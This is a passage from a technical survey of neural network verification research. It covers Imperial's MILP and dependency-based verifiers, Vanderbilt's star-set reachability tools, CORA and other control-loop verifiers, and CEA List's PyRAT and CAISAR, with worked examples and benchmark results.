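If d = 1, the second and third constraints force c = a, and the first then requires a ≥ 0. If d = 0, the first and fourth force c = 0, and the second requires a ≤ 0. So d = 1 means that the neuron is active, and the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. (Lomuscio and Maganti use 1 for inactive, and one large constant M in place of each 2.)

A MILP solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints cancels d and leaves 2c ≤ a + 2, or c ≤ a/2 + 1, which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. Every point in the triangle is still allowed, because d = c/2 satisfies all four constraints there. The solver therefore gets a first bound of 3 on the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and then splits on d.

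A larger constant gives looser bounds. With 10 in place of 2, the same addition gives c ≤ a/2 + 5, and the first bound on y is 11. Later MILP tools therefore compute each neuron's range first and use its limits as the constants.

Lomuscio and Maganti also allowed for rounding errors, which could make a reachable output look unreachable. They let each layer's equations be off by a small amount, had the solver minimise the total, and accepted totals up to 10^−6.

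They tried the method on a network with three layers of 16 ReLUs that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The solver proved three of four properties. The fourth required the network to favour pushing right by a set margin when the cart was near the left end of its track, and the solver found a counterexample in under a second. The solver took 40 seconds on their largest network, a text classifier with 512 ReLUs, but they had fixed 950 of its 1,000 inputs and already knew that a solution existed.

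### Networks inside a closed system

In a multi-agent system, an agent's actions change what it observes next, so checking its network on one input region is not enough. Control engineers had the same problem with networks that steer physical systems. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system of neural agents and their environment ever reaches a given state. The group therefore checked only what can happen within a fixed number of steps.

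The group's tool VenMAS covers agents that perceive their surroundings through a network and choose actions by ordinary rules. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of a strategy from MCMAS. VenMAS checks whether an agent can bring about a result whatever the others do, or whether the result holds whatever that agent does. It translates each check into one or more MILPs, encoding the networks again for every step.

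The test involved two aircraft, each with its own collision-avoidance system of nine networks with 315 ReLUs each. Every second the system issues advice, and the pilot chooses between two accelerations that comply with it. One aircraft starts out descending and the other climbing, with less than 100 feet of vertical separation. The question was whether the first pilot has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 feet apart after a given number of seconds. These are the solving times for the version that uses a single MILP:

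| Seconds ahead | Other aircraft 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 4.2 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 303 s | 994 s | 0.67 s | 0.85 s |
| 4 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.2 s | 3.4 s |
| 5 | over an hour | over an hour | 9.6 s | 9.2 s |

The aircraft in these tests were 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so even the longest results cover only a fifth of the encounter. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) later extended the approach to systems with any number of agents.

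### Venus and dependencies between neurons

Venus checks single networks. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Elena Botoeva from Lomuscio's group developed it with Jan Kronqvist and Ruth Misener, who specialise in optimisation. Venus keeps the MILP encoding and adds dependencies, which are cases where the state of one ReLU fixes the state of another. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) describes them.

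Suppose the allowed inputs of the example network have x1 ≥ 0. The inputs of its two ReLUs, a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, then can't both be negative, as in the impossible case that beta-CROWN detects. So if a is inactive, b must be active. Venus gives the solver this dependency as the constraint d_a + d_b ≥ 1, which rules out both being inactive. Each dependency removes a quarter of all combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The removed case is harmless here because y is 0 in it, but a search over hundreds of neurons might otherwise visit such impossible cases many times.

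To find dependencies within a layer, Venus sets one neuron's input to zero and computes the range of another neuron's input. With a = 0, b equals 2·x1. The published test requires this range to lie strictly above zero, so it would find the dependency for x1 ≥ 0.1 but miss it for x1 ≥ 0, where b can equal 0. To find dependencies between layers, Venus sets a neuron's output to zero and recalculates the next layer. A neuron with input ReLU(a) − 0.5, for example, must be inactive whenever a is.

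Venus repeats this analysis during the solver's search, because more dependencies appear once some neurons have a fixed state. Running the analysis too often slows the search, so Venus runs it at only a small fraction of the steps. Venus also repeatedly halves the input region along the input that fixes the most ReLUs on average. When further splitting no longer seems worthwhile, it gives the pieces to the MILP solver.

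Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with Marabou, Neurify and NSVerify, the group's earlier MILP tool, allowing an hour per query and 24 hours per set:

| Tool | Digit queries solved, of 100 | Colour-image queries solved, of 100 | ACAS Xu queries solved, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 100 | 6 |
| Neurify | 65 | 76 | 167 |
| Marabou | 0 | 0 | 156 |

Marabou and NSVerify reached the 24-hour limit on the sets where they solved almost nothing, so they may not have tried most of those queries. Dependencies had no part in the ACAS Xu result, because Botoeva and colleagues switched the analysis off for that set. They also tested the additions one at a time on the digit queries:

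| Version of Venus | Queries solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 98 | 38.2 s |
| Dependencies only | 98 | 25.8 s |
| Tighter relaxation only | 100 | 36.0 s |
| All additions | 100 | 26.5 s |

The tighter relaxation, which treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it, let Venus solve the last two queries, and dependencies cut the average time by about a third. These additions explain only part of Venus's lead over NSVerify, because Venus without them already solved more queries in half the total time. In 2021 Kouvaros and Lomuscio also used dependencies to choose which ReLU to split.

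### VeriNet

VeriNet began in 2019 as Patrick Henriksen's master's thesis, which Lomuscio supervised. It doesn't encode the hidden neurons for a solver. Like Neurify, it computes linear bounds on the output and gives only those to a linear programming solver. For each undecided ReLU it uses the same parallelogram as DeepZ, with an error term that ranges from 0 to 1 in the example:

y = x1 + e_a + e_b.

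Each error term measures how much looseness a neuron adds to the bound. VeriNet splits the neuron whose error affects the output most, whereas Neurify works through the layers in order.

Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, also added a search for violations inside the proof loop. Take the false property y ≤ 1.5:

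1. The bounds allow any input at which x1 + 2 exceeds 1.5. Suppose the solver returns (0.5, 0).
2. VeriNet runs the network there and gets y = 1, which is not a violation.
3. From that point it follows the gradient. Since y rises by 2 for every unit of x1, a step of 0.3 leads to (0.8, 0), where y is 1.6. The answer is SAT.

Neurify would have split a neuron after step 2. On three fully connected digit classifiers with up to 1,024 ReLUs, VeriNet found every violation in less than a second, while Neurify failed to find several within an hour. Only one of VeriNet's 453 violations needed any splitting, so nearly all of this improvement came from the gradient search. On proofs that needed splits, VeriNet was usually about ten times faster.

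VeriNet also handled a colour-image classifier with 56,384 ReLUs, which Henriksen and Lomuscio believed was the largest network that a complete method had verified. It proved the classifier robust on 37 of 50 images when each pixel could change by up to a fifth of a brightness level, and on none when the limit was half a level. Ordinary image files store pixels in whole levels, so they cannot represent changes this small.

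Henriksen and Lomuscio worked out which straight line above a sigmoid curve leaves the smallest area between them. They use the line joining the curve's end points if it stays above the curve, and otherwise the tangent at the middle of the range. If neither line stays above the curve, they use the tangent that passes through the curve's lower end point. The method is sound for these functions only in exact arithmetic. They acknowledged that VeriNet ignores floating-point rounding, but knew of no case where this had mattered for robustness.

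### DEEPSPLIT

The 2020 rule for choosing splits counts only what a neuron's own error adds to the output. A split also narrows the ranges of later neurons, which makes their relaxations tighter. In *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), Henriksen and Lomuscio score each neuron by the sum of these two effects, which they call direct and indirect.

Suppose a third ReLU, h = ReLU(y − 1), follows the two in the example, and the property to prove is h ≤ 1.5. The input of h lies between −2 and 2, so its own error is at most 1. The errors from a and b are halved before they reach the output, so their direct effects are 0.5 each. The older rule would therefore split h first. That split is wasted because the bound stays at 2 when h is active. The verifier must still split a and b, and splitting those two alone would have proved the property.

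The error from a makes up 1 of the 2 in h's upper limit, so DEEPSPLIT also adds half of h's score to a's. This brings a's score to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, equal to h's. In larger networks, an early neuron affects many later ones and receives a share of each one's score.

On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 ReLUs, the new rule needed 8,643 cases per query on average, while the older rule, which considered only the direct effect, needed 174,040. Both versions solved 75 queries, but the older rule took 13.6 times as long. The tool also added bounds calculated by back-substitution, as in ETH Zurich's DeepPoly. Without them, it solved 72 queries and took 176 times as long.

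Henriksen and Lomuscio then ran six tools on networks from the 2020 competition, on one machine with half an hour per query. On fully connected networks, DEEPSPLIT proved 109 properties and found 68 violations. Among the other tools, Stony Brook's nnenum proved the most properties, 107, and VeriNet found the most violations, 66. On convolutional networks, ERAN proved more properties than DEEPSPLIT, 251 to 240, but found only 3 violations to DEEPSPLIT's 42. The comparison left out tools that relied on graphics processors, such as Oxford's, so the reported speed-ups of 7 to 157 times over the best competing tools hold only among tools for ordinary processors.

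### Semidefinite relaxations

The group also worked on Stanford's semidefinite relaxation, whose main drawback is that it uses a single matrix with a row and a column for every neuron. In 2021 Ben Batten, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Yang Zheng broke this into smaller matrices, each covering neighbouring layers, and added the upper line of the triangle relaxation for each ReLU. They reported that their method was tighter and about ten times faster than earlier semidefinite methods. It still analysed a network in one pass, without splitting the query into cases.

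### What became of the tools

VeriNet came second in the 2021 competition and third in 2022. Neither VeriNet nor Venus was among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and neither seems to be under active development. On its software page, the Imperial group, now called SAIL, refers Venus users to papers from 2020 and 2021. Lomuscio says he began his current work, on AI agents and on models that combine images and language, in 2025.

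Part of the work moved into a company, Safe Intelligence, which sponsored the 2026 competition. According to Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, Lomuscio founded it as a university spinout in 2021 and is its chief technology officer, and Steven Willmott is its chief executive. UKTN's *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m* (2025) reports a £4.15 million funding round backed by Amadeus Capital Partners.

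The company's methods now differ somewhat from those of Venus and VeriNet. A profile published with Michal Cichra's talk *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* describes the method H²V, which checks whether an image classifier withstands rotation, scaling and shifting. It relies on a limit on how fast the network's output can change, similar to the Lipschitz constants in Oxford's DeepGO. The company reported using it on classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, though the guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Its 2026 product, Spec27, generates tests for AI applications and agents from a description of the expected behaviour, without access to the model's internals.

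Botoeva moved to the University of Kent, where she co-wrote Bright. According to Ladner and colleagues, Bright uses JAX, a library for fast numerical computing, and is designed to let researchers easily add their own rules for choosing splits. It can also pass some cases to a MILP solver, as Venus did with the pieces of its input region.

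## Vanderbilt, Stony Brook and Munich: verifiers from the analysis of control systems

A computer that controls a machine repeatedly reads the machine's state, issues a command and holds that command for perhaps a tenth of a second. Reachability analysis computes every state the machine can reach from a given set of starting states. If the computed set contains no unsafe state, every possible run from those starting states is safe. Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University, Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University and Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich worked on this problem first and turned to neural networks when engineers began using them as controllers.

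A yes-or-no answer about the network is not enough to analyze such a loop. The commands that the network can issue determine which states the machine can reach next, and those states are the network's next inputs. The analysis therefore needs the whole output set at every step, and it has to track which command belongs to which state. Suppose a position x lies between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller moves the machine by −x/2, so the position halves every time. If the analysis keeps only the range of the command, from −0.5 to 0.5, it must assume that any command can follow any position, and the range of positions grows by half at each step. After ten steps it extends to about 58 on either side, while the true limit is about 0.001.

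### Star sets

Bak and Duggirala used star sets in 2017 to analyse large linear systems. Two years later Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied them to ReLU networks. A star set consists of a centre c, directions v1 to vm, and a list of linear constraints on the numbers α1 to αm. It contains every point

c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose α values satisfy the constraints. A zonotope is the special case in which each α lies between −1 and 1 and nothing else links them.

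Both operations that a ReLU network needs are simple on a star. A linear layer multiplies the centre and the directions by the weights and leaves the constraints unchanged. Cutting the set along a plane, as a ReLU split does, only adds one constraint. Vanderbilt's earlier method used ordinary polyhedra, which take much longer to pass through linear layers. The star version was more than 70 times faster on average.

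For the example network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the input square is a star with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both α values between −1 and 1. The first layer changes the directions to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives the diamond of possible pairs (a, b), where a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Splitting on the signs of a and b cuts the diamond into four stars. The method then sets the coordinate of each inactive neuron to 0.

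| Case | Added constraints | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | 2·α1 | 0 to 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | α1 + α2 ≥ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | α1 + α2 | 0 to 2 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≥ 0 | α1 − α2 | 0 to 2 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | α1 + α2 ≤ 0, α1 − α2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the exact range of y is 0 to 2, and y ≤ 2.5 holds. Branch-and-bound needed only three cases for this property because it could stop as soon as a bound fell below 2.5. The exact star method splits every undecided ReLU whatever the property, but its result can be used to check any other property of y without a second run.

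The result also contains every violation, because here the α values are the inputs themselves. For the false property y ≤ 1.5, the first star gives the violating inputs with x1 > 0.75 and |x2| ≤ x1. The next two stars each add a small triangle at a corner of the square. Together they make up the 14% of inputs that break the property. In one test on an ACAS Xu network, the exact output set had 421 stars, far fewer than the theoretical maximum of 2^300. Sixty reached the forbidden region, and Tran and colleagues used them to build the complete set of violating inputs in about a second.

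### Approximate stars and the ACAS Xu tests

The number of stars can still grow too large, so the group added an approximate method that keeps a single star. For each undecided ReLU, it adds one new α for the neuron's output and the three constraints of the triangle relaxation. In the example, the new numbers are α3 and α4, and the constraints allow their sum, y, to be at most 3. The star keeps both lower lines for each neuron, whereas DeepPoly keeps only one. The extra precision takes time, because the method has to solve linear programs to find each neuron's range, while a zonotope's range can be computed directly from its centre and directions.

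Tran and colleagues ran the methods on 17 ACAS Xu queries, all about true properties:

| Method | Proved, of 17 | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, as in DeepZ | 5 | about 0.1 s |
| One lower line, as in DeepPoly | 6 | 5 to 6 s |
| Approximate star | 14 | 6 to 14 s |
| Exact star, 90 cores | 17 | 6 to 1,481 s |
| Reluplex | 17 | 42 to 5,986 s |

They had rewritten DeepZ and DeepPoly inside their own tool, so the times are weak evidence of how fast ETH Zurich's code runs. The exact method was 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, but only because it ran on parallel hardware. On one network it took 790 seconds on a single core and 80 seconds on ten cores, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. *NNV* (2020) extends the comparison of approximate methods to all 45 networks. For property 4, the approximate star method proved 32 of them safe, the zonotope method proved one, and the DeepPoly-style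 method proved none.

Star sets also work for other piecewise linear activation functions. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) applies them to the unit step and the hard sigmoid in HyPro, a C++ tool. The exact analysis of ACAS Xu property 2 had not finished on three networks after 48 hours.

### From images to graphs and videos

For convolutional networks, *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) replaces the vectors with images, so the centre and each direction of an ImageStar are images. If an attacker may brighten one pixel, the centre is the original photograph and the only direction is an image that is black except at that pixel. A convolution filters the centre and each direction separately, and the constraints stay the same. The number of directions grows with the number of pixels that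 may change. If all 150,528 values of a VGG16 input could vary, the first star alone would hold about 23 billion numbers. This helps explain why such tools can verify queries on a network of that size when only a few pixels may change.

The Vanderbilt group put these methods into NNV, a MATLAB toolbox that could also analyse networks inside control loops. *NNV 2.0*, by Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, added support for recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and neural differential equations, in which a network describes how a quantity changes over time. *NNV3*, by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), changes what the directions of a star represent.

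In ModelStar, the directions come from the weights. Suppose the example network receives the fixed input (1, 0) and each weight in its first layer may be off by up to 0.1. Then a and b each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, independently of each other, and the exact range of y is 1.8 to 2.2. If weights in several layers vary, their errors are multiplied together, and ModelStar encloses the result in a larger star. Tumlin and colleagues tested weight changes as large as those from rounding to 8 bits, but they changed only one layer at a time, while rounding normally affects all layers. With changes in one layer of a digit classifier, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images keep their class, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

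VolumeStar uses whole videos as its centre and directions. On a classifier of four-frame clips of digits, it verified 7 of 10 clips when every pixel could change by 3/255, taking about 36 seconds each. GraphStar handles graph neural networks, which pass values between connected nodes, and Tumlin and colleagues tested it on the voltages of a model power grid with 24 nodes. NNV3 can also check fairness, for instance that changing a person's sensitive attribute never changes a prediction about them. It proved this for 87% to 89% of the people tested with two small classifiers of census data. Tumlin and colleagues call their tests feasibility demonstrations, since most have no competing tool to compare with.

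NNV is now well behind on the older problems. In 2026 its exact method timed out on 17 of 40 ACAS Xu queries, although NeuralSAT had solved nearly all such queries in 2023 with the same 15-minute limit. On 30 queries about colour-image classifiers, NNV found ten violations but did not prove any of the properties.

### nnenum

Bak, a co-author of the ImageStar work, built nnenum to keep the completeness of exact stars while avoiding most of the splitting. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), it combines three kinds of zonotope with approximate stars and splits ReLUs in parallel. The faster shapes are enough for easy queries, and nnenum needs the slower ones only where those fail.

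On the example network, neither zonotopes nor the approximate star can prove y ≤ 2.5, so nnenum has to split. It needs only the same three cases as branch-and-bound, while exact stars produce four, and on a network with hundreds of neurons the saving can be very large. In exchange, nnenum does not compute the complete output set, which the competition does not require.

Like most of NNV, nnenum relies on linear programs and runs on CPUs. Its developers have reduced its memory use and added simpler bounds. Bak and Doug Wehbe created a newer tool, vibecheck, with an AI coding assistant. It combines zonotopes and stars with branch-and-bound on GPUs.

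### n2v and the conformal mode

NNV requires a MATLAB licence, and machine-learning researchers mostly work in Python. The Vanderbilt group therefore rewrote it as n2v, which works directly with PyTorch and uses HiGHS, a free linear programming solver. Ladner and colleagues report that the aim was to make the tool easier to adopt. Both NNV3 and n2v also have a mode for networks that are too large for stars, based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns observed errors into a margin for future ones. For each query it works as follows:

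1. It draws random inputs from the allowed region and trains a simpler model to imitate the network on them.
2. It draws a second sample, the calibration set, and measures how far the simpler model's outputs are from the network's.
3. It computes the simpler model's output set and enlarges it by a margin that covers nearly all of these errors.
4. It checks the enlarged set against the property like any other star.

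Tumlin and colleagues used settings that guarantee, with at least 99.9% confidence, that the enlarged set contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the same distribution. This required 9,230 calibration inputs. If the set missed more than 0.1% of inputs, the chance of finding fewer than two misses in a random sample of that size would be less than one in a thousand. The mode returned UNSAT on three queries about TinyYOLO, an object detector, in about two minutes each.

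An UNSAT result from this mode can be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In the example network, y ≤ 1.997 is false, but only 0.075% of inputs violate it, so a set that leaves out all of them still meets the 99.9% requirement. Attackers look for such rare inputs. Randomised smoothing also has a 0.1% figure, but that is the chance that a certificate is wrong, and a correct certificate covers every change within the stated distance.

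Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both list the conformal mode among the methods NNV used in the competition. The rules have no separate category for probabilistic answers, so an UNSAT result obtained this way scores the same as a proof unless another tool finds a violation.

### CORA

Althoff presented CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyzer, in 2015 as a MATLAB toolbox for physical systems. For single networks, it passes zonotopes through each layer by matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process a batch of cases at once. CORA can split on inputs and on neurons at the same time.

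It also shrinks the region in which a violation could lie, much as relaxed clipping does in alpha-beta-CROWN. In the example, only the inputs with x1 above 0.5 remain, which make up a quarter of the square. The zonotope bound over this smaller region is low enough to prove the property.

In control loops, the machine's equations often contain squares, products and sines. If x lies between −1 and 1, the pair (x, x²) follows a curve. An ordinary zonotope that encloses this curve also contains impossible pairs such as (0, 1). CORA therefore switches to polynomial zonotopes, which may contain powers and products of the shared numbers. They can represent the curve exactly as (e, e²), with e between −1 and 1.

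### Networks inside the loop

Since these groups mainly wanted to verify whole control systems, VNN-COMP measures only part of their work. The ARCH workshop, on applied verification for continuous and hybrid systems, runs a friendly competition that does not rank tools and has a category for control systems containing neural networks. Five tools entered this category in 2024, including CORA and NNV, and *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) notes speed-ups of up to ten times over the year before. Five tools entered again in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). NNV was absent in 2026, although Vanderbilt researchers led that year's report (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

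That left CORA and three others. CROWN-Reach, from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, computes bounds on the network with CROWN and describes the machine by Taylor models, polynomials that come with an interval for their error. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax, developed at Georgia Tech, relies on intervals and CROWN bounds. These are some of the times they needed for a proof:

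| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Drone reaches and holds its altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no proof | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no proof | – |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
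| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | no proof | – | no proof | – |

A dash means the team reported no result. No tool was best in every case, and the drone results depended heavily on the representation. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes, while JuliaReach succeeded only when it cut each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

In both navigation rows, the same robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates a controller's weights from individual states, while set-based training, which CORA also offers, updates them from the outputs for a whole set of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the ordinarily trained one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, so the size of the speedup may not carry over to other systems,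 but the speedup is consistent with results from certified training of image classifiers.

Simulating a physical system introduces numerical errors, so a simulated violation does not prove a real one. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one shows a violation, it repeats that run with reachability analysis to confirm it. In a collision-avoidance benchmark with nine networks, the tools proved the aircraft safe for some initial climb rates and found violations for others. Imperial's VenMAS had analysed a similar encounter with two equipped aircraft.

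Results also depend on how a team interprets the problem. The immrax team assumes that the network acts continuously, whereas the other tools let it act only at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three proved the property, so the same controller can be safe when it acts every 0.05 seconds and fail when it acts continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report immrax's result on a benchmark for controlling a rotating body as a violation in one place and a proof in another.

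The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than many networks that verifiers can analyse outside a control loop. They are difficult to verify because each pass through the loop adds error to the set. In one benchmark, a controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 passes. CORA was the only tool with a reported proof, which covered 40% of the original range of each starting value.

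No tool has solved the docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its speed limit, which depends on the spacecraft's distance and is the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. But the CORA team found that the set of reachable states it computed grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, which would be a problem under any speed limit. JuliaReach proved the requirement only after halving the range of starting speeds.

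## French research institutes: verification for aerospace and defence

French work on neural network verification comes largely from public institutes that already analysed flight software. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser by Patrick and Radhia Cousot's group in Paris, proved that the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. CEA List, a software institute of the French atomic energy commission, developed Caveat, a proof tool that Airbus used instead of some unit tests on the A380, and now maintains Frama-C, an open platform for analysing C programs. These tools help manufacturers, who must convince a certification authority that their software is safe. Since 2011, aviation rules have explicitly let a sound proof replace some of the testing.

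At CEA, Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot used zonotopes to bound rounding errors in control programs. Their work also contributed to the use of zonotopes, years later, in neural network verifiers such as ETH Zurich's DeepZ.

CEA List started developing PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool), a neural network verifier, in 2019. PyRAT's funders include the French state's France 2030 programme and a European Defence Fund project called AINCEPTION.

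### PyRAT's shapes

PyRAT passes several shapes through a network at once and combines the resulting bounds. For the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), intervals bound y between 0 and 4 and a zonotope bounds it between −1 and 3, so y must lie between 0 and 3.

Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe two more precise variants. A constrained zonotope adds two facts for every undecided ReLU: its output is at least 0 and at least its input. To use these facts without a linear programming solver, which would make rounding errors of its own, PyRAT gives each fact a multiplier λ ≥ 0, as MN-BaB and beta-CROWN do with their constraints. In the example, the zonotope describes the output as

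y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2,

where e1 and e2 are error terms between −1 and 1. Both ReLU outputs are at least 0 and they add up to y, so subtracting λ times each of them gives

y ≥ (1 − λ)(x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2).

The lower bound is −1 when λ = 0, −0.5 when λ = 0.5, and 0, the true minimum, when λ = 1. The upper bound stays at 3 because the added facts only bound the ReLUs from below.

A hybrid zonotope also has variables that can only be −1 or 1. These let one shape cover both linear pieces of every ReLU, so it represents the network exactly and would give the true maximum of 2. But finding that maximum requires a mixed-integer program like those that Imperial's Venus solves.

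On a CPU, PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards, as DeepZ does, so its proofs hold for the network computed with exact real numbers. It can't control rounding this way on a GPU, so analyses of large networks that run there for speed lack this guarantee.

### Choosing where to split

If the limits are too loose, PyRAT splits either the input region or individual ReLUs. For input splits it uses a heuristic called ReCIPH, which scores each input by its coefficient in the output's zonotope multiplied by the width of its range. In the example, x1 has coefficient 1 and x2 has coefficient 0, because its two effects cancel. Both ranges have width 2, so the scores are 2 and 0. To prove y ≤ 2.5, PyRAT would therefore cut x1 twice:

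| Range of x1 | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

This avoids the tie that Oxford's BaBSB produces between the first cuts on x1 and x2. But ReCIPH's score can also be misleading, because x2 scores 0 even though it clearly affects the output, which equals |x2| at x1 = 0.

To choose which ReLU neuron to split, PyRAT multiplies each neuron's influence on the output by the change that fixing its state would cause. Lemesle and colleagues note that this score ignores the effect on later neurons, which Imperial's DEEPSPLIT includes.

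### What the experiments showed

Lemesle and colleagues tested the variants on a laptop, using one processor thread, with a graphics processor for the image classifier. The four sets were:

- four properties of a small network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms, from work with the engineering company Technip Energies
- 60 queries about networks that approximate a controller
- the competition's ACAS Xu queries, under its time limit
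- 100 robustness queries about an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters

The table gives the number of queries each variant settled, by a proof or a violation:

| Variant | Mooring lines, of 4 | Controllers, of 60 | ACAS Xu, of 186 | Images, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, no splitting | 0 | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| Constrained zonotopes, no splitting | 0 | 10 | 55 | 20 |
| Zonotopes, input splitting | 4 | 60 | 178 | – |
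| Constrained zonotopes, input splitting | 4 | 60 | 185 | 20 |
| Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splitting | 4 | 19 | 125 | 44 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 | 11 | 36 | – |

As in Oxford's tests, input splitting worked best on the networks with few inputs and was no help on the images.

Hybrid zonotopes, the exact representation, were the fastest on the smallest network, proving all four mooring-line properties in 6 seconds while the other successful variants took 95 to 140. They lost this advantage on the larger networks, where the integer programs became too big to solve in time.

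More precise shapes also require fewer analyses, but each one takes longer. On the hardest mooring-line property, plain zonotopes needed 10,113 analyses, constrained zonotopes with input splitting needed 2,967, and constrained zonotopes with ReLU splitting needed 1,067. Each analysis took about 0.006 seconds with plain zonotopes and 0.03 with constrained ones. Plain zonotopes were therefore faster on the controllers, and constrained ones were faster on ACAS Xu, where the queries took longer to prove.

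Of the 44 image queries that PyRAT settled with ReLU splitting, 32 were proofs and 12 were violations found by attacks. Lemesle and colleagues identify the low number of proofs as PyRAT's main weakness. In the 2024 competition, PyRAT had about 500 more timeouts than alpha-beta-CROWN, about 400 of them on true properties.

Certified training narrows that gap. Developers in the French industrial programme Confiance.ai used it to train easily verifiable classifiers for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The networks were 95% accurate, and for more than 90% of the test images, PyRAT proved that small changes to the image would not alter the classification.

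### The competition and queries about two networks

PyRAT came third in the competition in 2023, second in 2024, and third again in 2025 and 2026. Its team chose a machine without a graphics processor for 2025 and one with a graphics processor for 2026.

The 2026 version also accepts queries about several networks at once, written in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the team relied on zonotopes for this because they preserve the dependence on shared inputs. Suppose a query compares the example network with an exact copy. Each zonotope alone gives a range from −1 to 3, so the difference could be anything from −4 to 4. If both zonotopes use the same x1, it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, and the difference lies between −2 and 2. The true difference is 0, and the remaining range comes from the ReLU error terms, which the two copies don't share.

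PyRAT is closed source, though CEA gives researchers and teachers a free licence.

### CAISAR: one specification for many verifiers

The older VNN-LIB format makes even a simple property laborious to write. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robustness for a classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes. This property takes one line of mathematics but about two thousand lines of VNN-LIB, because the format needs separate statements for every input. The user must also negate the property by hand and produce a new file for each image.

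CAISAR, an open-source platform from CEA List, lets the user write a property once, in a language based on WhyML. WhyML is the language of Why3, a French platform for proving programs correct. For the example network, the user would state that y ≤ 2.5 for all x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. CAISAR translates this into the form each verifier expects. A specification can also refer to a file of images, so a user can state robustness once and check it for every image in the file.

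This is useful partly because verifiers have different strengths. A user can send an ACAS Xu property to PyRAT and an image property to alpha-beta-CROWN without rewriting either. CAISAR's tutorial, Frama-C's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, uses the collision-avoidance networks because they have few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

Cordeiro and colleagues, who include CAISAR and PyRAT developers, also point out that WhyML's types can't record the size of a network's input, so a mismatch shows up only when the program runs. Vehicle, a competing language, catches such errors beforehand and can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the surrounding system, but it works with far fewer verifiers. CAISAR could handle properties involving several networks before VNN-LIB 2.0 did. The new format makes CAISAR less distinctive, though its users still have to describe a violation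 of the property instead of the property itself.

### A collision-avoidance system with a proved fallback

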